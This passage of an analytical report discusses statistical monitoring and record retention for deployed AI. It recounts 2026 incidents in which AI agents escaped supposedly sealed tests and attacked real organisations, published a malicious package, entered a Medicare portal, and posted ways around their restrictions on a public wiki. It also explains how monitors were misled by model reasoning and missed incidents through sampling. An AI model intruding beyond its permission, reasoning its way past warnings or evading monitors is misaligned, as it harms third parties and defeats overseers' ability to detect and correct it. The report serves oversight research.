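The correction depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the classifier's specificity. If the actual false-alarm rate were 0.9 per 1,000 and the company believed it was 1.0, the company would estimate a true rate of 1.0 per 10,000 as roughly zero. A 2% increase in the false-alarm rate, from 1.00 to 1.02 per 1,000, would look the same as the 20% rise in harm. This could easily happen when an update changes a model's style, because the classifier may misread more of its harmless answers. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 2% would take almost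 ten million conversations already known to be harmless.

To correct the rate of misbehaviour a classifier finds, companies need a set of conversations labelled by both people and the classifier, ideally a fresh one for each major update. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) says that uncorrected rates are generally biased and that researchers typically report them without a confidence interval. Even a corrected rate carries uncertainty from the labelled set. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected confidence interval for the difference included zero, so there might have been no difference. If an insensitive classifier flags nothing, as happened with one dataset in *Catching One in Five*, the correction formula cannot recover the true rate, and someone has to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier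 passed.

### Which conversations to sample

Few companies will want to keep every transcript for years. A company that keeps 1% of them can either pick conversations at random or pick people at random and keep all their conversations, which takes up about the same space but preserves different evidence.

Suppose someone has 40 conversations over several months. A 1% sample of conversations has a 67% chance of including none of them and only a 6% chance of including two or more. A 1% sample of people includes all 40 conversations for about one such user in 100 and none for the others. Of the two samples, only the sample of people could show someone growing more dependent on a chatbot. The company can choose people by applying a fixed rule to their pseudonymous identifiers, so that the same people stay in the sample from month to month.

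Sampling people is less efficient than sampling individual conversations for measuring an overall rate, because conversations with the same person tend to be alike. The required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of conversations per person and r is how strongly they are correlated. With 40 conversations per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the company needs almost three times as many conversations as it would with a random sample of conversations. The privacy risk also differs, because the company stores the whole history of a few people instead of scattered conversations from many.

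Even a good sample of people may contain very few severe cases. If a product has ten million users and one in 100,000 falls into a delusional spiral, there are 100 such people, and a 1% sample of users would include one of them on average.

Sampling by topic can reduce the number of records needed far more when the company knows where a fault is likely to occur. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about painkiller doses and all the faulty advice occurs in those conversations. An overall fault rate of 1.0 in 10,000 is then 10% of dosage conversations, and the rise to 1.2 takes it to 12%. About 1,500 dosage conversations would be enough to detect this rise if the normal rate is known and the labels are perfect. It would still take about 1.5 million conversations overall to get that many, but the company would have to keep and check only the 1,500. False alarms also matter much less when real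 cases make up a tenth of the sample.

Sampling heavily from known risky topics only works for topics that somebody has thought to watch. To cover everything else, a company could add a smaller random sample of the remaining conversations. It would need to record how likely each conversation was to be chosen, because otherwise nobody could later combine the two samples into an unbiased estimate of the overall rate of misbehaviour.

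### Comparing people with themselves

Two groups of users may differ in ways that no log records. Self-controlled designs avoid this problem by comparing different periods for the same person, so anything that stays constant, such as personality or a long-term illness, cannot explain the result. The case-crossover study of rofecoxib used such a design. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, describe another study that did, which compared people's use of the antibiotic clarithromycin in the 14 days before a heart attack with their use in 100 other 14-day periods.

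A related method, the self-controlled case series, starts from the exposure and compares how often harm occurs just after it with how often it occurs at other times in the same people. An AI provider could treat an update as the exposure. Suppose 60 people mention sending a message they regret, 20 in the four weeks before an update and 40 in the four weeks after, so the rate doubles. This comparison needs no separate group of unaffected users, but it needs records that link each person's conversations from before and after the update.

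Such a comparison would have helped to explain why the rate of potentially harmful conversations rose among those that Claude users rated. If the rate had also risen among people who left ratings throughout the year, a change in who left ratings could not have been the whole cause.

These designs have strict conditions that much of the slow harm from AI does not meet. Bots and colleagues explain that the designs work best when the effect of the exposure is short-lived and the harm starts suddenly on a known date. Growing dependence on a chatbot meets neither condition. The designs also do not directly show how common the harm is.

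If everyone receives an update on the same day, a news event that week could produce the same before-and-after difference as the update. A staggered release helps separate the two, because users still on the old version should be affected by the news but not by the update. Bots and colleagues describe a similar correction, the case-time-control design, which measures the general trend in people without the outcome and divides it out of the estimate.

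### When the model keeps changing

The calculations so far are for a product whose model doesn't change, but a provider may replace the model snapshot several times a year. To test each of twelve snapshots separately for a 20% rise, with a known normal rate and perfect labels, the provider would need 1.65 million conversations per snapshot, or about 20 million in total. Running twelve tests also makes a false alarm more likely, so the provider would need even more conversations to keep that risk at the level of a single test.

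A small customer has little chance of detecting such a rise within one version. If a version lasts a month and the customer has 50,000 conversations in that time, the rate would have to rise to about two and a half times its starting level for the customer to have an 80% chance of noticing.

Combining records from different versions gives a larger sample but can hide a fault in one of them. If a bad snapshot doubles the rate for one month, the average for the year rises by only about 8%. Pooling makes sense when the suspected cause lies outside the model, such as a faulty leaflet that several versions retrieved in the same way, or when there is good evidence that the versions behave alike in the relevant respect. Investigators can still separate the versions later using the snapshot code in each record.

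Evidence that two versions of a model behave alike usually comes from giving both the same questions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This would detect a model that had started refusing medical questions, but not one whose advice had changed from "every four hours" to "every three hours", because both versions answered. The paper also recommends scoring correctness.

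Two versions can also look alike because the test was too small to tell them apart. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes stating how large a change each test could have missed. The method first compares two sets of answers from the same model to measure how much results vary by chance. The smallest change the test has an 80% chance of detecting is then 2.8 standard errors, and halving that change takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 percentage points in one model and 11 in another.

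That precision is useful for common behaviours but not for rare ones. Three percentage points is 300 in 10,000, so two versions could pass as equivalent on a general test even if one gave dangerous advice hundreds of times as often. A test made up only of dosage questions would do much better, because it would have to detect a difference between 10% and 12%.

The settings have to match too. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then measured how often it turned down offers of extra resources or influence. When the model reasoned before answering, it was indistinguishable from a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it turned down the offers 30 percentage points less often than that version. A company that had compared the two versions only with reasoning on might have pooled their records and missed a large change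 for customers who had turned reasoning off to save money.

There is also some evidence that models change while their names stay the same. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That is possible, but a model's answers vary from run to run, so a single failure is weak evidence without repeated runs on each day.

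For slow drift, the choice of comparison matters as much as the number of records. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends keeping a model's original pattern of responses as a reference, and gives separate formulas for comparing new behaviour with the previous period and with the original. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and each of twelve updates raises that rate by 2%. Detecting the first increase would take about 156 million conversations, even with perfect labels and a known starting rate, so a company that compared each version only with the one before would probably approve all twelve. Together, the updates raise the rate by 27%, which the company could detect with fewer than a million conversations if it still knew the original rate.

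### Proposals for monitoring deployed AI

Several researchers want companies to adopt formal statistics of this kind. Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in healthcare is too often manual and sporadic, and propose two tests. The first checks whether the data have changed, for example because a hospital now treats older patients. The second checks whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a tolerance set in advance. If it has, staff look for the groups of patients most affected, because an average can hide a serious decline in one group.

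The main obstacle is that performance tests need correct answers for comparison, and in medicine these often arrive late or never. Dolin and colleagues suggest asking experts to label only the most informative cases. Their proposal covers models that predict things like diagnoses, and they explicitly exclude language models, for which the correct answer is often harder to determine.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring language models with sequential tests. A company would score each interaction for a property such as safety or accuracy, learn how the scores normally vary, and run a test that raises an alarm when they shift. Xie stresses that interactions are not independent, because people adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later answers. The Poisson test and the sample sizes above assume independence, so they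 are probably too optimistic for a product in which a few heavy users account for many of the cases.

So far there is little evidence on how these methods perform in live AI products. Xie's article is an argument, with no data from a deployed system. Kaplan tested two small models and created the drift deliberately. The results show that the method can detect a large change in behaviour, but not how well it would work on the updates that providers actually make. Xie also points out that an alarm may mean the old guarantees no longer apply and the company has to establish a new normal rate. In the example of the 20% rise, that would take millions more conversations from the new version, and the company would be much less likely to notice a second change during that time.

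## Searching old transcripts for a behaviour nobody was looking for

Monthly counts can track a fault only after somebody has defined it. When a company learns of a new kind of misbehaviour, its staff have to search the stored transcripts. Anthropic did this several times in 2026 and described what its searches found and missed.

### Three searches for the same kind of incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.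 By the next day they had found three incidents.

In all three cases, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

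The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and neither had Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. The three incidents involved six runs, and a random 5% sample would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of those runs.

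US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, because the evidence was in storage for months and the company searched it only after a competitor's disclosure. But it searched within days of that disclosure, much faster than regulators acted on benfluorex after its chemical relatives left the market.

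Anthropic used an AI agent for the July search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine.

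Anthropic described the fourth incident in September 2026, in a longer analysis of all four. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

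### Why the scan had two stages

The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It discarded 98% of the transcripts, so Claude had to review only the remaining 2%. This saves a lot of reading because the transcripts can be extremely long. Each run in the four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model did not find the real company until action 1,816 of 2,074, so a reviewer who read only the beginning would have seen an ordinary exercise.

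Many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage, but it should miss as little as possible, because nobody looks again at what it discards. The second stage has to raise fewer false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. The people checking also make mistakes. When Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed training environments, staff dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

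The misses from each stage add up. If the first stage keeps 95% of real cases and the second identifies 90% of those, the scan finds about 86%. Anthropic's scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four incidents make a very small test. A scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The staff also knew what these four looked like before they ran the scan.

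Staff could test the scan by planting several hundred known cases, altered so that they don't closely resemble the originals, and counting how many it catches. This would be more informative than reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 470,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts.

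The result also applies only to behaviour that leaves the signs the first stage searched for. If a model sabotaged a file without going online, its transcript might contain no public web address, in which case Claude would never have reviewed it.

### When a whole set is missing

The July search missed the January incident because it did not cover that transcript, so a better scanner would not have helped. Missing transcripts are often a bigger problem than an imperfect scanner. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. A scanner that missed one bad run in ten would miss all four only once in 10,000 tries, if its errors were independent. But any scanner would have missed all four if they were in a folder that the search did not cover. Companies tend to file transcripts by product, period or partner, so one missing set can easily contain every example of a fault.

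The missing set also moved the earliest known incident from April back to January and lengthened the detection lag to about seven months. In July, Anthropic had noted, with some caution, that only the newest of its three models stopped after recognising a real target, which would fit with more advanced models behaving better. The fourth incident involved the oldest model of all, which tried eight times to abandon the exercise but couldn't because of a fault in the test software. It tried to stop because its target had become unreachable, rather than out of concern for anyone else, but the case still makes the apparent improvement from older to newer models less clear.

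Staff can discover that a set of transcripts is missing only if they have an independent count of what should be there. They could use usage counts for this, comparing the number of runs the servers handled with the number of transcripts in the archive for each month and each partner, and investigating any gap. Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Nobody could confidently rule out other incidents without knowing what the runs covered.

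Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs, which list the outside addresses a machine contacts. Such logs could have revealed the open connection even if the transcripts were in the wrong place. Anthropic accepts in its July report that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Some activity leaves no transcript to search. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's assessment of its own risks, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on an Anthropic computing cluster. The agent was working for an employee whose AI use the company did not log, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks this was an accident and that the agent had meant to remove just the jobs it had started itself, but the company has no record to confirm this.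 thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's plan to gather and keep logs of "all critical AI development activities" and have AI analyse them.

### Eleven months without flags

The Risk Report also describes a much larger gap, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts in detail. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

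Anyone who later counted the flags would have found none from the contractors, just as they would have after eleven months of perfect behaviour. A company can avoid this confusion by storing the classifier's score for every exchange, including the low ones, so that a missing score means the classifier did not run.

Anthropic still had the text, so it used Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than any that existed when the gap began, to read every message people had sent during those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to obtain harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served either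 harmless or harmful purposes.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This conclusion is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. The Risk Report concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of the vendors, and that person's requests would have looked much like their colleagues'. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, about 35 of the 378 could still be bad even though the review of those 30 found nothing.

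The short conversations are reassuring only if nobody spread a project over many of them. To check that, staff would need pseudonymous identifiers to group the transcripts by contractor. The search also covered people's messages but not the model's answers, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that received a dangerous reply.

Still, Anthropic could examine the exchanges because it had stored their text. If it had kept flags for years but deleted the text after a month, it would have had no flags for 133 million exchanges. Building a better classifier later would not have helped, because there would have been no text to run it on. The discovery also led Anthropic to revise its previous Risk Report, from February, which had not covered the contractor platforms. It raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low, and said that other gaps of this kind now seemed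 more likely.

### Changing one fact and running the model again

After finding an incident, investigators can look for its cause by resampling, much as doctors stop and restart a drug to see whether it causes a symptom. They cut a stored transcript at a chosen point, change one fact in it, and have the same model continue from there many times. They also run the unchanged version many times for comparison. Unlike a patient, the model can start again from the same point hundreds of times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

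Anthropic used this method on the incidents it had found in July. Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that its target was a real company but carried on. The researchers wanted to know what would have stopped it.

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Continuations that acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
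| Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all limited to reading |
| Added a message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Someone could have guessed this from the transcript, but reading alone would not have tested it.

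Mythos 5 was less responsive. The researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of continuations in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. Telling it explicitly that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

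The timing of a warning also mattered. When a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing Mythos 5 read, the model stopped immediately in 90% of continuations. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped immediately in 40%. Over a long agent run, a model could therefore drift away from instructions it followed at first, and a test of one or two steps would not detect this.

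Resampling also undermined the most hopeful finding of the July report, that the research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original transcript had recorded an unusual outcome. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. But if its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

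In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude treated the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and were reckless, and that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after publishing its July account, nobody could have corrected that account.

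These experiments have weaknesses. In longer continuations, another Claude model invents the tools' replies, which may be unrealistic. The transcript before the cut still contains earlier misbehaviour, which may influence what follows. An AI grader also decides whether the model took the harmful action. Anthropic is therefore more confident in the differences between versions than in any single percentage.

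The researchers could also question a model in the middle of a transcript, much as Herbst and colleagues questioned the mothers in the DES study. Anthropic says it trusts this method and the model's written reasoning more than resampling, because researchers have more experience with them. That ranking is debatable, because the models' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the real company, but when the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

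### What a rerun needs

A faithful rerun needs the exact input the model had at the time, which may differ from the full log. When a run becomes too long, the surrounding software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, a step called compaction. This happened twice during the Mythos 5 run, and after the second compaction, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged real-world harm jumped from near zero to about 40%. An archive that stores all 1,881 actions but not the compacted text would not be enough to reconstruct the model's input near the end of the run.

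The rerun also needs the original model snapshot. Anthropic replayed key moments from the incidents on nine models and measured how often each chose not to proceed at the next step. These are approximate results for the original model and two newer ones:

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |
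| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |

Suppose Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Opus 5 and deleted the old weights before anyone found the incident. Investigators who replayed the transcript on Opus 5 would have seen it decline every time. They might reasonably have concluded that the original attack was a rare accident, even though Mythos 5 went ahead with it in about three-quarters of its continuations.

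Preserving only the models that customers can use would not be enough either. Two of the four incidents involved versions that Anthropic never released, the research model and the early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Opus 4.6. Anthropic could still question that checkpoint at least seven months after the incident, so it had evidently kept the weights. For a model that changes often, the archive should include every snapshot that handled real work, along with the software and settings needed to run it.

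A provider can withdraw a model from sale and still keep its weights. The provider's own investigators can then run the old model, but a business customer or outside researcher needs permission. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing with METR both this kind of access and access to the transcripts. Old weights have to be protected from theft, but keeping them exposes far less about individual users than keeping their conversations does.

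### Replaying old conversations on new models

A company can also replay old transcripts to test a new model before release. The replays suggest that Mythos 5.1 would behave better than the models involved in the incidents, while Opus 5 did no better than the research model on that model's transcript. But each new model started from a situation that another model had created, and in most of these tests it took only one turn. The new model might never have got into that situation on its own, or it might have held back for that turn and attacked later.

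To test whole runs from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake. A stored transcript should contain fewer clues that the model is in a test, because its earlier tool results came from real systems, at least until someone has to invent the next result.

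Replaying could be especially useful for detecting slow harm, because the questions stay the same. If the pharmacy chain replayed last winter's dosage questions on each new snapshot, a change in its customers could not explain a change in the answers. If the provider had kept last winter's snapshot, the chain could also measure a baseline it never measured at the time. It could generate as many fresh answers as it needed from a few thousand old questions. It would also have to supply that winter's leaflets and instructions, or it would be testing a combination that never existed.

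Replaying stored conversations with a new model works much less well for harm that builds up in one person. A user who had received a different answer in January would probably have written a different message in February, so the stored conversation stops being realistic once the new model's answers differ from the old one's. Replaying can show whether a new model would encourage a delusion at a given moment, but not how that person's next six months would have gone.

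### When a model's reasoning misleads the reviewer

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the July incidents. One was an AI monitor that reads stored records after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated and nobody was at risk. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

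The research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. It did not flag the tool calls and results alone, perhaps because the damage was hard to recognise from them. An investigator should therefore search both with and without the reasoning, which is possible only if the archive stores it in a separate field. Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts could have had the same weakness if it relied on the models' reasoning to judge what had happened.

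Sampling would have made the monitor's weakness worse. According to ai.rud.is, the monitor covered 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the incidents occurred. If it picked actions at random, it would have seen about four of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions, with roughly a 4% chance of flagging any of them. If the full transcript is stored, staff can examine every action and repeat the search when they learn how the monitor was misled.

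### From internal records to customers' conversations

Anthropic made all of these discoveries in records of tests, training, internal work and contractors' exchanges, where customer privacy did not limit the search. Some customers, by contrast, have zero data retention agreements, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards longer storage for its most capable models, but only for 30 days. Under that limit, the January transcript would have been deleted before anyone looked for it in August.

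The behaviour in these incidents was also easy to search for, because a web address is a clear marker. Wrong advice about painkillers has no such marker, but staff could search for the topic. Suppose a provider had ninety days of conversations from a product with ten million a day, or 900 million in total. If one in 1,000 was about painkiller doses, a search for drug names would leave about 900,000 for a more careful model to read, roughly a tenth of the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed. Staff would need to include common brand names and misspellings, and the search would still miss people who described their tablets without naming them.

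Growing dependence on a chatbot has no marker or single topic, and each conversation may look harmless. A first stage that judged one conversation at a time could discard the transcripts that reveal the pattern. The first stage would have to compare each person's conversations over several months before discarding any. That requires the long, linked histories that are hardest to justify keeping, and Anthropic did not try it in any of its searches for these incidents.

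## Joining records held by different organisations

One company's transcripts cover only its own side of events, however well they are searched. When an agent sends a request to someone else's website, the AI provider can see the request, the reply and perhaps the model's reasoning. The website's owner can see what arrived, what changed on the server and what else was happening there at the time. A similar gap arises when people use several chatbots. Someone might develop a delusion while talking to one company's model and act on it a few months later after talking to another's, and neither company would have enough of the history to notice.

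### The German wiki

In late August 2026, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They found it on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents added roughly 17,000 posts, in which they swapped answers to timed tasks and ways around their restrictions.

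The wiki's public records were enough to establish what the agents had posted and when. A moderator had deleted pages in June, but the researchers could rebuild them from the surviving edit history. According to tbreak (2026), the agents first tried to edit on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. They stopped on 22 June. These dates span six weeks, although press reports often describe two months of activity. Slade Byrd later told Fortune (2026) that new findings pointed to activity before and after that period.

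It was harder to tell who had run the agents. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, the cloud service OpenAI relies on, and roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. But anyone can name an account after a company, and Azure has many other customers, as The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* points out. The best clue was a visit to the wiki from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco on 21 June, the day before the editing stopped. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. That is probably right, though a test that happened to end on 22 June would have left the same entries.

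The researchers had no reasoning traces, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that they had to make educated guesses about some of what happened. The purpose of the exercise was also unclear. Ars Technica thought it was probably a test of hacking ability, whereas SiliconANGLE described timed web searches. The researchers counted more than 3,700 account names, but agents could choose their own names, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how many agents had done the same task without touching the wiki. The researchers therefore could not say whether the behaviour was typical or a rare failure in an enormous number of runs.

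OpenAI at first said it could not respond to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity was hacking (The Next Web, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). On 5 September, the day after the report came out, it confirmed that the agents were its own. It said it had treated such behaviour as a research question rather than a security matter, and promised a framework for reporting it. It did not say what it had known or when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). By mid-September it had published the framework and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

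OpenAI confirmed that it ran the agents, which outsiders could not establish from the public logs. It could probably also have produced a better list of affected sites than anyone else by searching its stored tool calls for every address its agents had written to. Outsiders had to find the sites one at a time. In a news report carried by Euronext, Von Arx said her group had found credible traces on 23 more sites and that all such counts were incomplete. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

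Some site owners searched their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unpublished edits and tried to use two of its tools to fetch data from other websites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation could count requests but could not see what the agents were trying to do, and it described some of them only as "likely operated by OpenAI". It was also concerned by how much effort the search took. A volunteer with six small wikis could hardly do the same.

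### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second case, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still the morning of 18 June in San Francisco, and 18 June is the date the prime minister gave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). An investigator comparing the two organisations' logs would need to know which time zone each log used.

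OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access, counting from the American date. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it the following afternoon, and they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

This delay matters for retention because both organisations' records have to last until somebody compares them. If the agency had kept its server logs for only sixty days, it would have deleted the relevant entries in mid-August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. An affected organisation cannot know how long another company will take to discover an incident and report it.

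The two sides agreed there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, but their accounts differed on other points. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the prime minister's allegation that the agent had written files to an internal server. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* concerns possible access to passwords or similar secrets. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examines whether the agent had needed to break in at all.

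| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | Other accounts | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Its email said the agent created and read back a small test file | The prime minister said it wrote files to an internal server | Files and creation times on the server, and the agent's tool calls |
| Credentials | Its review found no evidence of access | iTnews reported access | The settings files as they were in June, and the tool results |
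| Way in | The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface | The prime minister said it got around repeated refusals; Martin found that the site's code pointed to an address that needed no login | The full sequence of requests, from both sides |

The dispute about files arose partly from what OpenAI chose to publish. On 24 September, Novaknown observed that the company's public account did not support the prime minister's allegation. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had mentioned a test file in a private email, which ABC News later obtained. The prime minister may have meant only that file, or others as well. Anyone with the agent's tool calls and a list of the files on the server could check, but on 25 September Martin reported that neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

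Both statements about credentials could have been made in good faith. OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and settings files often contain passwords. A reviewer at OpenAI might not recognise a string of characters as a password, whereas the agency's staff would know what it gave access to.

Martin relied on archived copies of the website, and neither side controlled those copies. They show that the agent may have reached the portal just by following the site's own code. That weakens the case for calling the access a hack. But OpenAI's email describes the agent making the server carry out instructions, which goes further than opening an unprotected page.

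### Evidence outside the transcript

Representative Casar asked Anthropic for "non-transcript evidence" of the incidents it had found in July. He later explained that he wanted to rule out the possibility that a model had reasoned its way out of a correct conclusion, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that it was in a simulation. He also objected that, because Anthropic had withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents.

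The software around a model records its tool calls and their results, so these are harder for the model to distort than its reasoning, which it writes itself. These records can still be incomplete. If an agent starts a program that contacts fifty outside addresses and then prints "done", the transcript may contain only the command and that one word, while a network log would list all fifty addresses. Server logs, edit histories and archived web pages are also useful because the AI company does not control them.

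The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 produced unusually good evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave outside investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to their main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning. If the investigators matched Hugging Face's logs against the transcripts, any logged action that appeared in no transcript would point to a missing run.

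METR says that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that there was so much data that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the terms of the review, which Nolan reports covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards.

Records held by different organisations are much easier to match if they share an identifier. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, tells customers to keep request and response IDs and tool calls when the company's monitor blocks a request. A customer can then quote one of these IDs to help the provider find the exact exchange.

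Site owners like Leitner have no equivalent. A provider could attach a code to every web request its agents make, so that the owner could report the code and the provider could use it to find the run. The software around the model would have to add the code, since an agent trying to avoid detection might leave it out. Wikimedia has asked for something similar, so that website owners can easily identify AI companies' systems. The code would not need to reveal anything about the user, but it should change with each task, because a site could use a repeated code to track that person.

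### How Sentinel combines records without collecting them

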